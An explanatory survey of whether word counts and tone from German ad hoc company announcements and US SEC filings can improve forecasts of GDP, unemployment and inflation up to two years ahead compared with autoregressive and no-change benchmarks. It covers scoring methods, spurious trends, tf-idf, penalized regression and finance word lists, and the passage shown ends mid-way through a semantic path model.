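# Financial news text as a predictor of macroeconomic indicators up to two years ahead, compared with time-series benchmarks

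## The indicators, the texts and the benchmarks

Macroeconomic forecasters try to predict figures such as gross domestic product (GDP), unemployment and inflation some months or years ahead. Most begin with the past values of the series itself and add other economic data or their own judgment. In recent decades researchers have also tried financial text. They turn company announcements, regulatory filings and newspaper articles into numbers, for example by counting words, and use those numbers as extra predictors.

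*News-based forecasts of macroeconomic indicators* (Feuerriegel and Gordon, 2018) tests whether several thousand announcements by German listed companies can improve on forecasts made from an indicator's past values alone. It covers seven German series and euro-area GDP. For the level of German unemployment, the announcements improved the forecast 24 months ahead but not one to twelve months ahead. The value of this result depends a good deal on the simple forecast used for comparison.

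### The indicators

GDP is the market value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, and statistical offices publish it quarterly. The unemployment rate, inflation (the yearly change in the price of a basket of goods and services) and the industrial production index, which measures the output of industry, come out monthly. Two other monthly indices summarize surveys. Business confidence reflects how companies judge their production, orders and inventories, and consumer confidence reflects what households expect for the immediate future. The yield on the ten-year German government bond changes every trading day, though forecasting studies often use one value a month.

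These series need not move together. The table gives the yearly averages that Feuerriegel and Gordon list for Germany in 2007 and 2009, before and after the financial crisis.

| Indicator | New figure | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per quarter, billion euros | quarterly | 628.3 | 615.1 |
| Unemployment rate, % | monthly | 8.80 | 7.85 |
| Inflation, % | monthly | 2.30 | 0.31 |
| Industrial production index | monthly | 107.6 | 89.2 |
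| Business confidence index | monthly | 101.9 | 97.3 |
| Consumer confidence index | monthly | 101.7 | 97.3 |
| Ten-year bond yield, % | daily | 4.24 | 3.26 |

Industrial production fell by 17 percent and GDP by 2 percent, yet unemployment was lower in 2009 than in 2007. Forecasts based on gloomy company news in 2008 would have got the direction right for industrial production but wrong for unemployment.

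Apart from bond yields, all of these figures arrive late. Destatis, the German statistical office, has published its first GDP figure 30 days after the end of the quarter since July 2020, down from 45 days before, according to its *GDP flash estimate t+30*. On 1 May 2015, the latest GDP figure available to a forecaster was therefore the one for October to December 2014. The delays also differ between series. The *Statistical release calendar* of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, for May 2024 lists estimated consumer prices for May alongside producer prices for April, industrial orders for March and detailed national accounts for the first quarter.

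German GDP figures change after they are published. Destatis (2025) reported that its July 2025 revision changed quarterly GDP data by between −0.7 and +0.6 percentage points. Those are large corrections for an economy whose GDP in the third quarter of 2025 was 0.3 percent higher than a year earlier. With the third-quarter release, Destatis (2025) also raised second-quarter growth by another 0.1 percentage points, and in July 2026 Destatis (2026) reopened results as far back as 2011 for revision.

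A forecasting method tested on today's version of the figures uses numbers that nobody had at the time. Real-time data avoid this problem because they are the figures as first published and known on the forecast date, before later revisions. The Bundesbank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia both keep archives of dated snapshots. The tester must still decide whether to score a forecast against the first published figure or the latest one, and the choice can change the result. Company announcements are mostly unaffected by revision, since a notice from 2001 has the same wording today. If anything, then, a test on revised data favors forecasts from past values over forecasts from text.

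### The texts and their authors

An ad hoc announcement is a notice that a listed company in Germany must publish at once when it has news that could move its share price. *Ad hoc disclosure*, a guide from the German financial supervisor BaFin, explains that the rule is meant to keep insiders from having an advantage over other investors. The duty now rests on Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, in force since July 2016. According to *MAR Guidelines on delay in the disclosure of inside information* (2026), a consultation paper from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, the duty covers information that is precise, not yet public, related to the company or its securities, and likely to have a significant effect on the price. The company must send the announcement out through media that reach the whole of Europe, keep it on its website for at least five years, and send it to BaFin,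 which can fine the company if the announcement is late, false or missing. BaFin's *Form and content of the ad hoc disclosure* prescribes the header "Disclosure of inside information".

The 80,813 announcements in the German study run from July 1996 to April 2016, before the EU regulation. They fall under the older German Securities Trading Act, which, as BaFin points out, required publication "without undue delay", while the EU regulation requires it "as soon as possible". Companies issued 8,817 announcements in 2001, at the end of the dot-com boom, but only 2,811 in 2015, and the average length rose from 233 words in 1997 to 489 in 2015. Raw word counts from different years are therefore hard to compare.

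Companies can also legally delay an announcement if they have a legitimate interest in doing so and can keep the matter confidential. Until recently, the delay also had to be unlikely to mislead the public. Since 5 June 2026, companies have had to announce only the final event of a drawn-out process, not its intermediate steps. The advisory firm Rödl (2026) notes that German companies therefore no longer need to make and record formal decisions to delay announcing those steps. Many of them were already using the delay, so the flow of announcements may change less than the rule did, but new notices will differ somewhat from those used to fit earlier models.

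The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires American public companies to file an annual report on Form 10-K and an unaudited report on Form 10-Q for each of the first three quarters of the financial year. The largest companies have 60 days to file the annual report and 40 to file the quarterly one, while the smallest have 90 and 45. Companies use Form 8-K, the closest American equivalent of the ad hoc announcement, to report major events, usually within four business days (SEC, *Form 8-K*). All of these forms go into EDGAR, a public database. Ravula (2021), in *Text Analysis in Financial Disclosures*, reports that it held about 1.55 million 8-Ks, 575,000 10-Qs and 183,000 10-Ks up to the end of 2018.

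The US government publishes its first GDP estimate about a month after a quarter ends, so a 10-Q can reach the public after the GDP figure for the same quarter. If it helps a forecaster, it probably does so through what managers write about the future. Ravula makes a related case for text over accounting numbers, which look backward and which managers have motives to dress up. (Managers have the same motives when they write.)

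There is some evidence that company text contains information about future sales. Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi (2026), in *Accounting for News*, studied 466,000 Forms 8-K from 2014 to 2023, each with the time the SEC accepted it. The wording explained only about a twentieth of the variance in share-price moves on the day, but it accounted for 28 percent of the relation between the price move and the company's sales growth over the following year. The relation extended to sales in quarters that began after the filing. The study covers individual companies over one year, so it does not test whether text can predict national unemployment over two years.

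Forecasters may have fewer company reports to draw on. On 5 May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies replace the quarterly 10-Q with a half-yearly report, which the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) names Form 10-S. A company that switched would file two periodic reports a year instead of four. The plan was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) set out the view of a group of Wharton professors that it overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

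Earnings calls are telephone conferences that many companies hold after they release their results. Executives read out prepared remarks and then answer questions from analysts, so outsiders choose the subjects in the second half, which is unusual for company texts. Commercial providers sell the transcripts. Newswires such as Reuters and Dow Jones publish short, time-stamped items for traders, a mixture of reporting and companies' own press releases. Journalists and editors decide what newspapers cover, so newspaper archives contain government budgets, strikes and interest rates as well as profits, and they also reflect what editors think their readers want. Company disclosures cover listed firms and leave out most of the public sector and most small businesses, which matters when forecasting the whole economy.

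### Three simple forecasts

A text forecast needs something to beat. Most studies use an autoregressive (AR) model, a regression of the series on its own past values. When the forecaster fits it directly to a horizon of h periods, the equation is

Y(t+h) = a + b1·Y(t) + b2·Y(t−1) + ... + bp·Y(t−p+1) + error

Here Y(t) is the latest value, p is the number of past values used, and a and b1 to bp are coefficients. The forecaster chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared errors on past data. AR1 uses one past value and AR6 uses six. To forecast 24 months ahead "directly", the forecaster pairs each month's value with the value 24 months later and fits the equation to those pairs, instead of fitting a one-month equation and applying it 24 times. The direct method leaves less data for fitting, because only 236 of 260 monthly values have a partner 24 months later. Feuerriegel and Gordon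 start their version one period further back, with Y(t−1), which in effect assumes that the current month's figure is not out yet.

The no-change (or random-walk) forecast is that the series will keep its latest value, and the historical-mean forecast is that it will equal its past average. The AR model becomes the no-change forecast when a is 0, b1 is 1 and the other coefficients are 0, and it becomes the historical mean when every b is 0 and a is the past average. The AR model therefore does at least as well as either on the data used to fit it. On later data it can lose to either, because its coefficients may suit a period that has ended, and this risk tends to grow with the horizon.

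Which benchmark is hardest to beat depends on the series. At the end of 2007, the latest yearly average of German unemployment was 8.80 percent, and the mean since 1997 was 9.37 percent. The 2009 average was 7.85 percent, so the no-change forecast missed by 0.95 points and the historical mean by 1.52. A text model that missed by 1.2 points would beat the historical mean but not the no-change forecast. Consumer confidence, by contrast, tends to return to its long-run average of about 100. It stood at 96.7 in 2008 and 100.6 in 2010, so the no-change forecast missed by almost 4 points and the long-run average by 0.6.

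"Forecasting GDP" can also mean forecasting either its level or its growth, which are different tasks. German GDP averaged 628 billion euros a quarter in 2007, 640 billion in 2008 and 615 billion in 2009. A no-change forecast of the 2009 level, made from the 2008 figure, is off by 4 percent, which looks respectable. Expressed as growth, the same forecast is zero for a year when GDP fell by 4 percent, so it misses the recession entirely. A no-change forecast of the growth rate is even worse, because it carries forward the 1.9 percent growth of 2008. GDP levels trend upward, so almost any method that starts from the latest value will track them fairly closely. This does not help in forecasting growth rates, so good results for one task do not show that a method works for the other.

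### Scoring the forecasts

A backtest is an out-of-sample test on past data in which the tester fits the model to earlier dates and scores it on later ones. Feuerriegel and Gordon fitted their models to the first 60 percent of the period and scored them on the last 40 percent. The order of the dates matters even when the tester never scores a model on the data it was fitted to. Wang and colleagues estimated that the text of 8-Ks accounted for 5.4 percent of the variance of share-price moves from 2017 to 2023 when they fitted the model to the other quarters of the decade, later ones included, and 4.7 percent when they used only earlier data.

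Forecasts are usually scored by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. Relative RMSE divides this by the RMSE of a benchmark, so a value below 1 means the forecasts beat the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark misses unemployment by 0.1 percentage points on one date and by 0.7 on another, while a text model misses by 0.4 both times. The benchmark's squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25, so its RMSE is 0.5. The text model's RMSE is 0.4, so its relative RMSE is 0.8, a gain of 20 percent. The average miss is 0.4 points for both, but squaring gives extra weight to the benchmark's one large miss. The same text forecasts would have a relative RMSE of 1.33 against a better benchmark with an RMSE of 0.3, and would count as a failure.

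A ratio below 1 can also occur by chance. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard check in 1995. Their test takes the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors on each date, averages these differences, and divides the average by its standard error. A result far from zero is unlikely if the two methods are equally accurate on average. Feuerriegel and Gordon use a one-sided version, in which a p-value near 0 favors the text and a p-value near 1 favors the benchmark. A p-value of 0.98 in their results means that the text did clearly worse.

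Tests of forecast accuracy are less reliable at long horizons because the forecast periods overlap. Two 24-month forecasts made one month apart share 23 months, so their errors are correlated, and the standard error has to account for this. An eight-year test period contains 96 monthly forecast dates but only four non-overlapping two-year periods, and a single recession in one of them can determine the result.

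## Why text might, or might not, foresee the economy two years ahead

Two-year forecasts are hard to make and to test. The latest value of a series becomes less useful as the horizon grows, and for a simple series a single number determines how quickly its usefulness declines.

### How predictability fades

Take a monthly series that follows an AR1 model, and let y be its distance from its long-run average. Each month's value is the previous month's value multiplied by a coefficient φ (phi), plus a new shock e:

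y(t+1) = φ·y(t) + e(t+1)

For the series considered here φ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher φ means that departures from the average last longer. Applying the equation h times in a row gives

y(t+h) = φ^h·y(t) + e(t+h) + φ·e(t+h−1) + ... + φ^(h−1)·e(t+1)

On the forecast date, the forecaster knows y(t) but not the later shocks, which average zero, so the best forecast is φ^h·y(t). The forecast's variance is φ^(2h) times the variance of y, so φ^(2h) is the share of the variance that the forecaster can predict h months ahead.

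| Monthly φ | 1 month | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 29% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 79% | 62% |

A small difference in φ has little effect on next month's forecast but a large effect on the forecast two years ahead. At φ = 0.95, 9 percent of the variance 24 months ahead is predictable, so the RMSE is only about 4 percent lower than that of the historical mean.

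Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, measured the same quantity for real series. They define "forecast content" as one minus the ratio of a model's mean squared error to that of the historical mean. For an AR1 series with known coefficients, this is φ^(2h). Using data from 1969 to 2004, they found that the best forecasts of monthly growth in US industrial production had a content of at least 5 percent only one month ahead, and those of quarterly GDP growth only one quarter ahead. Twelve-month inflation still had a content of more than 10 percent after 36 months, the longest horizon they tried. They caution that a series whose average has shifted can look more persistent than it is, and that this is likely true of inflation. In the roughly eighty published forecasting studies they reviewed, the median maximum horizon for US GDP was eight quarters.

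Professional forecasters do little better. *The trouble with predictions* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) tests the average forecasts that Consensus Economics collects from research institutions and other professionals. For German GDP growth, the forecasts were informative up to one quarter ahead on one test and two quarters ahead on the other. For German consumer prices, the limits were two and three quarters. The samples are short, and the tests assume that the average of the series does not change, so the true limits may be somewhat longer. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) gives similar evidence. In its model, with parameters chosen to match German GDP forecasts, the typical error rises steeply between about 20 and 70 weeks ahead and barely changes beyond 80. These forecasters presumably read newspapers and company reports, so people with access to the text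 have not made informative forecasts far beyond three quarters either.

All of these limits are for growth rates. Levels are much more persistent.

### What a text signal would have to do

In the equation above, the error of a two-year forecast consists entirely of shocks that come after the forecast date. With φ = 0.95, shocks in the second year account for 77 percent of the error variance. Text can help by filling in figures that the statistical office has not yet published, but otherwise it can reduce the error only if it contains information about shocks that have not yet happened.

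If the tone of company announcements has a monthly persistence of 0.9, its correlation with its own value is 0.28 after 12 months and 0.08 after 24. If tone is correlated only with the economy of the same month, today's tone can explain at most 0.6 percent of the variance of the economy two years ahead. That effect is too small to detect in a sample the size of the German one. With 236 monthly pairs, two unrelated series with a persistence of 0.9 will show a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction by chance.

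A gain at 24 months therefore needs either a slow-moving signal or a slow effect on the economy. Even a brief signal can have a slow effect, as when a company announces a new plant this month and hires the workers in two years. A slow-moving signal with a monthly persistence of 0.99, for example, keeps a correlation of 0.79 with itself over 24 months, but a signal this slow is hard to tell apart from a trend.

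### Reasons to expect a long signal

Managers decide on plants, hiring and cuts well before the results appear in national statistics, and some of what they write for investors concerns those decisions. Jha, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI, Managerial Expectations, and Economic Activity*, argue that managers' expectations matter for the economy because managers act on them and have detailed information that the public lacks. Listed American companies employ almost 30 percent of non-farm workers and produce more than a quarter of GDP, and corporate investment is the most volatile part of GDP. In the paper's regressions, a score of managers' optimism in earnings calls predicts US employment and production up to ten quarters ahead. A single announcement is mostly about one company's luck, but Germany's listed companies issued about 340 a month on average, and averaging over them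 removes much of what is specific to each.

Economists call information that arrives today about later changes in productivity a "news shock". If engineers show that a new process works, companies may invest and share prices may rise at once, though output per worker will not improve until the process is in use. Barsky and Sims, in *News Shocks*, use statistical methods to identify the shock that best explains the future course of technology but is unrelated to current surprises in it. By their estimate, news shocks account for most of the slow movement in US technology. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, in *What's News in Business Cycles*, fit a full model of the postwar US economy and attribute about half of the predicted fluctuations in output, consumption, investment and employment to anticipated shocks.

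*The Value of News* (Larsen and Thorsrud, 2015) sorted the articles of a business newspaper into topics and combined the most predictive topics into an index. Unexpected rises in the index led to large and persistent economic fluctuations and a permanent increase in productivity, which is how a news shock should behave.

The timing of these effects is less helpful for a two-year forecast. *Becoming Green* (2025), which estimates the effects of news about green technology, finds that investment rises immediately, keeps rising for about four quarters and then returns to normal, while productivity improves only later. If other news shocks work in the same way, text should help most in forecasting investment and industrial production about 12 months ahead, and at 24 months it would help only with series that follow productivity. Barsky and Sims find that good news goes with lower inflation, whereas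 *Becoming Green* finds that consumer prices rise weakly at first, so a forecaster could not say in advance whether good news should raise or lower an inflation forecast.

News text could also help predict the economy by affecting people's mood. Feuerriegel and Gordon suggest that a rise in negative news might lead companies to cut jobs and investment and consumers to cut spending, which would raise unemployment and hold prices down. They offer this as a possible explanation of their results and do not test it. The effects of unjustified optimism or pessimism seem to fade. Larsen and Thorsrud label movements in asset prices that are unrelated to their news index "noise", and find that these have only temporary effects on the economy. A month of gloomy announcements could well depress spending for a few quarters, but the effect would last two years only if the gloom were justified.

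### Reasons to doubt it

Ad hoc announcements are a poor source of information about companies' long-range plans. They mostly report what matters for the share price now, such as earnings, changes of management and legal trouble, and a company can hold back a plan that is still confidential. Some of the news also cancels out across companies, because when one firm announces that it has won a large contract, a competitor has often lost it, and national output is unchanged.

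Listed companies are also only part of the economy. On the American figures, over 70 percent of non-farm employees work outside them. The German announcements have a further problem because foreign companies listed in Germany must publish them too, as Feuerriegel and Gordon (2018) mention when describing the same collection in *Long-term stock index forecasting based on text mining of regulatory disclosures*. These companies may hire anywhere, as may German exporters.

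A more general objection is that market prices already reflect the information in the text. Feuerriegel and Gordon's stock-index study starts from a version of the efficient market hypothesis in which share prices reflect all public information. Prices do react strongly to ad hoc announcements, though they may react slightly late. Larsen and Thorsrud (2017), in *Asset returns, news topics, and media effects*, found that Norwegian share returns kept drifting in the direction of newspaper news, and that the effect grew from about 1 percentage point to a peak of 4 after 15 business days. That delay is three weeks, much shorter than the two years considered here. Wang and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case of their model where prices react completely to the news about growth in a text, later returns contribute nothing to the price reaction at any horizon.

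Other evidence on share prices supports the objection. Using a method from Beaudry and Portier, *The "News" View of Economic Fluctuations* shows that share price movements unrelated to current productivity come before most long-run movements in productivity in both Japan and the United States. This is good evidence that news about the distant future exists, but it also means that a forecaster can get at least some of that news from a share index alone. Text and prices also share information. *Business News and Business Cycles* (Bybee, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) finds that the topics of Wall Street Journal articles explain a quarter of the variation in US market returns.

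If share prices predict output, and text moves with share prices, then text will beat a forecast made only from past output. But it will add nothing for a forecaster who also uses share prices and credit spreads, the extra interest that risky companies pay over safe borrowers. The German macroeconomic study compares text only with past values, so it cannot show whether text adds anything to these market measures. However, text could in principle improve on share prices even if they reflect every word of it. A share price can rise because investors expect more growth or because they accept a lower return. The price alone does not show which, but the wording of an announcement sometimes does.

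Large sets of predictors have a discouraging record at long horizons. Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith condensed many economic series into a few common factors. In *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, they report that this improved short-horizon forecasts of output and investment growth but did not extend the maximum useful horizon. Word counts from news text are also a large set of predictors, though they may contain information that economic series do not.

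### Trends in the filings themselves

Text could also appear to predict the economy without containing any information about it. German announcements became much less frequent after 2001 and, according to the word counts in both of Feuerriegel and Gordon's studies, more than doubled in length after 1997. Their vocabulary presumably changed too, as lawyers added standard wording and the mix of listed companies shifted after the dot-com boom.

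German unemployment also trended, falling from 11.29 percent in 2005 to 4.69 percent in 2015, or about 0.66 points a year. In the yearly averages for 1997 to 2015, the correlation between the length of announcements and unemployment is −0.87. This leaves out 2008, for which the printed unemployment rate of 2.66 percent looks like a misprint. The correlation arises because both series trended, not because longer announcements create jobs. Any word that became steadily more common over these years would show a similar correlation, and a statistical model cannot distinguish such an accidental relation from a real one.

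A coincidental shared trend matters most at long horizons. Over one month, the trend moves unemployment by about 0.05 percentage points, so a forecast that repeats the latest value loses little by ignoring it. Over 24 months, it moves unemployment by 1.3 points, and a variable that only tracks the passage of time could predict a good part of that. Dividing word counts by the length of the text solves only part of the problem, because the mix of words also changes over time.

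A model could learn an accidental relation between the length of announcements and unemployment. From 1997 to 2007, which is most of the period on which Feuerriegel and Gordon fitted their models, the correlation between the two was only −0.35, because unemployment rose from 2001 to 2005 while announcements were also getting longer. A model fitted to those years would have learned the accidental relation only weakly, at least from length. Whether it learned one from particular words would have to be tested.

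### What the data should show

These accounts predict different patterns. The table sets out the gain that each would lead one to expect over a forecast from past values.

| Source of the gain | 1 month | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' plans and news shocks | small | largest, for investment and production | smaller, for series that follow productivity |
| Mood | moderate | small | none |
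| Reports of current events | moderate, because official figures arrive late | small | close to none |
| Information already in share prices | as large as the gain from share prices | the same | the same |
| Trends in the filings | close to none | small | largest, for levels that trend |

When a series is very persistent, its latest value leaves almost no room for text to improve a one-month forecast, so a missing gain at that horizon is only weak evidence against foresight. Longer horizons are more informative. Real foresight should usually appear at 12 months before it appears at 24, because few plans take effect only in the second year. A gain that is absent at 12 months and large at 24 looks more like a trend, and Feuerriegel and Gordon found this pattern for the level of German unemployment.

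Hiring lags behind other decisions, so a slow effect on unemployment remains possible. Two checks can help distinguish such an effect from a trend. If the gain in accuracy comes from a trend, it should shrink or disappear when the forecaster predicts the two-year change in unemployment instead of its level, and a simple count of the months should predict about as well as the words.

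## How text is turned into a forecast

A forecaster has to turn the words of company announcements into numbers before comparing them with a simple count of the months as a predictor. The usual way is to build a table with one row for each month or quarter and one column for each word, and use the columns as predictors in a regression. The table has many more columns than rows, which makes the regression difficult, and most of the methods in this section address this problem.

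### Building the table

The forecaster first combines all the announcements from a month, or from a quarter if the target is GDP, into one text. Longer announcements therefore count for more, and a small firm's words count as much as a large firm's. Feuerriegel and Gordon suggest weighting announcements by the company's market value, but leave that to future research.

Cleaning comes next. In their stock-index study, Feuerriegel and Gordon delete numbers, punctuation and "stop words" (common words such as "the" and "and"). They then cut each remaining word to its stem, so that "increase", "increased" and "increasing" all become "increas" and share a column. This loses some information. Without the numbers, a 4 percent fall in profits looks the same as a 40 percent fall, and standard English stop-word lists include "not". Stemming can also merge words with different meanings, such as "odd"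 and "odds" or "bitter" and "bitters". *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011), a study of American annual reports, gives these examples and lists the forms of each word by hand instead. Feuerriegel and Gordon also tried lemmatization, which reduces a word to its dictionary form, and found no clear advantage either way.

The forecaster then counts how often each stem occurs in each period and enters the counts in a term-document matrix. Feuerriegel and Gordon delete every word missing from more than a tenth of the periods. This keeps the matrix manageable, but it favors routine vocabulary. A word that companies first used in 2007 is missing from about half the periods between 1996 and 2016, so the rule deletes it, even if it was a good sign of the financial crisis.

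Suppose that, after cleaning, three months of announcements contain only four different stems:

| Month | profit | order | loss | insolv | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| February | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| March | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

March has twice as many words as January, so the raw counts are misleading. "Profit" occurs more often in March, but it makes up a smaller share of the text. Most studies therefore use a weighting called tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". A common version is

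w(t,j) = [n(t,j) / n(t)] · log(N / d(j))

where n(t,j) is the number of times word j occurs in period t, n(t) is the number of words in that period, N is the number of periods, and d(j) is the number of periods in which the word occurs at all. The term in square brackets is the word's share of the text. The logarithm is larger for words that occur in few periods. It is 0 for "profit", which occurs in all three months, 0.405 for "order" and "loss", and 1.099 for "insolv".

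| Month | profit | order | loss | insolv | Unemployment two months later, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 0.162 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| February | 0 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0 | 5.1 |
| March | 0 | 0 | 0.162 | 0.220 | 5.6 |

The last column pairs each row with the indicator's value h periods later, as the direct AR forecast pairs past values with a later one. Here h is 2, so January's words are in the same row as March's unemployment rate.

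Loughran and McDonald also take the logarithm of the word count. In their 50,115 annual reports, "loss" occurs 1.79 million times and "aggravates" ten times, and they think "loss" is unlikely to matter 179,000 times as much. The second factor cuts the weight of "loss" by more than nine tenths, because the word occurs in over 90 percent of the reports, and multiplies the weight of "aggravates" by about eight.

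This second factor probably matters less in the German study, because Feuerriegel and Gordon rescale every predictor to an average of zero and a variance of one before fitting. The logarithm multiplies a whole column by the same constant, which the rescaling cancels. It can still make a difference when a word occurs in every period, because the column is then all zeros, or when the forecaster combines the columns before rescaling them.

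### More words than quarters

For the quarterly indicators, Feuerriegel and Gordon have 536 word columns, and they mention that a single fold (one of the portions of data they use for tuning) may contain only 71 observations. The number may be even lower, because their GDP series have 86 quarterly values and they fit their models on 60 percent of these, or about 52.

The toy table shows what goes wrong. This equation fits its three unemployment figures exactly:

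Y = 5.0 + 1.23·loss + 1.82·insolv

So does this one:

Y = 5.4 − 2.47·order + 0.91·insolv

If companies write only about profits in April, all the weighted columns are zero. One equation then forecasts unemployment of 5.0 percent for June and the other 5.4 percent, and the data give no reason to prefer either. With 536 columns and 52 rows, infinitely many equations fit the past perfectly. Most of them fit both chance patterns in the period and any real relation, and they forecast badly, a problem called overfitting.

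Penalized regression reduces the problem by adding a cost for large coefficients. The forecaster chooses b0 and the coefficients bj to minimize

Σ [Y(t+h) − b0 − Σ bj·xj(t)]² + α1·Σ |bj| + α2·Σ bj²

where xj(t) is the weighted count of word j in period t, and α1 and α2 set the strength of the penalty. If α2 is zero, this is the lasso. If α1 is zero, it is ridge regression. The elastic net uses both penalties.

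A single predictor, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1, shows how the penalties differ. If ordinary least squares gives a positive coefficient b, ridge regression gives b/(1 + α2), and the lasso gives b − α1/2, or zero if that is negative. With a penalty of 1, a coefficient of 2 becomes 1 under ridge regression and 1.5 under the lasso, while a coefficient of 0.4 becomes 0.2 under ridge regression and exactly 0 under the lasso. The lasso therefore removes most words, and it generally keeps no more words than there are observations. Ridge regression keeps all of them with small coefficients. The lasso's short list is easier to read, but if two words rise and fall together, it tends to keep one of them somewhat arbitrarily, so little can be inferred from which words it keeps.

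Another remedy is to combine the columns before fitting. Principal component regression replaces the 536 columns with a few weighted sums that capture as much of the variation in word use as possible, and uses these sums as predictors. Latent semantic analysis does much the same, usually without first subtracting the column averages. Neither method uses the indicator to form the sums, so if the main change in German announcements over twenty years was that they became longer and more legalistic, the first component will mostly measure that. Partial least squares instead forms sums that vary as closely as possible with the indicator. This gives more weight to relevant words but, with 52 quarters, also to words that moved with the indicator by chance.

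Feuerriegel and Gordon also use random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees and can pick up thresholds and interactions between words. A random forest's forecast is an average of values the indicator took in the fitting period, so it cannot fall below the lowest of those values. This is a serious limitation for a series that reaches new lows, as German unemployment did from about 2010.

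Finally, the forecaster can add the indicator's own past values to the table as extra columns. Feuerriegel and Gordon run every text model with the text alone, with one past value and with six. Combining these three options with seven learning methods and three forms of text input (weighted words, principal components and latent semantic analysis) gives 63 models for each indicator and horizon.

A text model that includes one past value of the indicator contains the AR1 model as a special case, but it can still forecast worse because the penalty may shrink the coefficient on the past value along with those on the words. Suppose unemployment is 2 points below its average and the AR1 coefficient is 0.95. The AR1 model forecasts 1.9 points below the average. If the penalty cuts the coefficient to 0.8, the text model starts from 1.6 points below, and the words would have to make up the 0.3-point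 difference. Exempting past values from the penalty avoids this and makes the comparison with the benchmark fairer.

### Word lists

A word list, or dictionary, avoids most of the overfitting because someone decides in advance which words belong together. Tone, for example, is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the total number of words. In their stock-index study, Feuerriegel and Gordon try this single score, separate shares of positive and negative words, and those two shares plus a share for uncertainty. These options give the table one, two and three text columns, respectively, instead of several hundred.

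The result depends on the word list. Many early studies used the negative words in the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, developed for psychology and sociology. When Loughran and McDonald applied it to American annual reports from 1994 to 2008, 73.8 percent of the matches were words that are not usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "capital", "board", "liability" and "vice" (usually from "vice-president"). In the toy example, the Harvard list includes both "order" and "loss", so 40 percent of January's words and 50 percent of February's count as negative. The finance list does not include "order", so the shares are 0 and 20 percent, and February looks much worse than January.

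Some of these errors are systematic. "Mine" accounted for over a quarter of the Harvard list's negative words in Coeur d'Alene Mines' 1999 report, and "cancer" is among the list's ten most frequent words in the pharmaceutical industry. An index for the whole economy could become more negative simply because more mining companies joined the stock exchange.

Loughran and McDonald made their own word lists by examining every word that occurred in at least 5 percent of the reports and considering its most likely use in a business document.

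| List | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2,337 | restated, litigation, unpaid |
| Positive | 353 | achieve, efficient, profitable |
| Uncertainty | 285 | approximate, contingency, fluctuate |
| Litigious | 731 | claimant, testimony, tort |
| Strong modal | 19 | always, must, will |
| Weak modal | 27 | could, might, possibly |

They do not count a positive word as positive if "not" or one of five similar words is among the three words before it, because companies often report bad news with phrases like "did not benefit". They don't correct negative words this way, since few companies write "not downgraded". This correction is impossible using only a table of word counts with stop words removed.

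Companies that used more of the finance list's negative words had lower stock returns in the four days after filing, while the Harvard list showed no such pattern. But the relation is weak: the correlation between the proportion of negative words and the return was −0.021 for the finance list and −0.004 for the Harvard list. With tf-idf weighting, the two lists gave similar results, presumably because the weighting reduces the influence of common words such as "cost".

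Finance word lists do not suit every text. *Which Text Matters* (Feldkircher, Prostmaier and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 text measures from 224 European Central Bank press conferences to see which were related to professional forecasters' inflation expectations. Its method estimates the probability that each measure belongs in the equation. It kept a score designed for the bank's own language and a general-purpose word list, and dropped the tone measure based on the Loughran–McDonald finance list. If a researcher had chosen one measure in advance, the conclusion would have depended on that choice.

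Word lists also miss context. Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*, point out that "lower" is usually good news before "inflation" and bad news before "growth". In their tests, a language model that processes whole sentences produced scores closer to human ratings of 588 articles than word lists did. A later section covers scoring text with language models.

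For long-horizon forecasts, the drift in tone is a bigger concern. In the annual reports that Loughran and McDonald studied, the average share of negative words rose steadily from about 1.1 percent to 1.7 percent between 1994 and 2008, in good years as well as bad. Unless this trend is removed, the tone series can appear to predict indicators two years ahead.

Isler (2025), in *Words Matter*, removes most of any steady drift in tone by comparing each American filing with the same company's filing for the same fiscal quarter a year earlier. If a company's negative share rises from 1.0 to 1.5 percent, its negative growth is 50 percent. If its positive share falls from 0.8 to 0.6 percent, its positive growth is −25 percent. Tone growth is positive growth minus negative growth, here −75 percent. Isler then averages tone growth across all companies that file in the same week, weighted by market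 value. Using one-year changes may also remove some slow-moving information that a two-year forecast needs.

A backtest with a word list can also involve a little hindsight, if the compilers chose words after seeing how companies wrote in a crisis. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) helps because it records the year each word was added to or removed from a list.

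### The semantic path model

A tone score gives every word on a list the same weight, which is crude. The lasso and ridge regression estimate a weight for each word but don't use the words' meanings. As a compromise, Feuerriegel and Gordon propose a semantic path model, which uses the word lists to sort words into categories and then estimates a weight for each word and category from the data.

The model has two linear stages. The first computes a score for each category i:

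z_i = Σ φ_ij·x_j

The sum runs only over the words j that belong to category i. x_j is the weighted count of word j, and φ_ij is the word's weight within the category. The second stage combines the scores into a forecast:

Y = ψ_0 + Σ ψ_i·z_i

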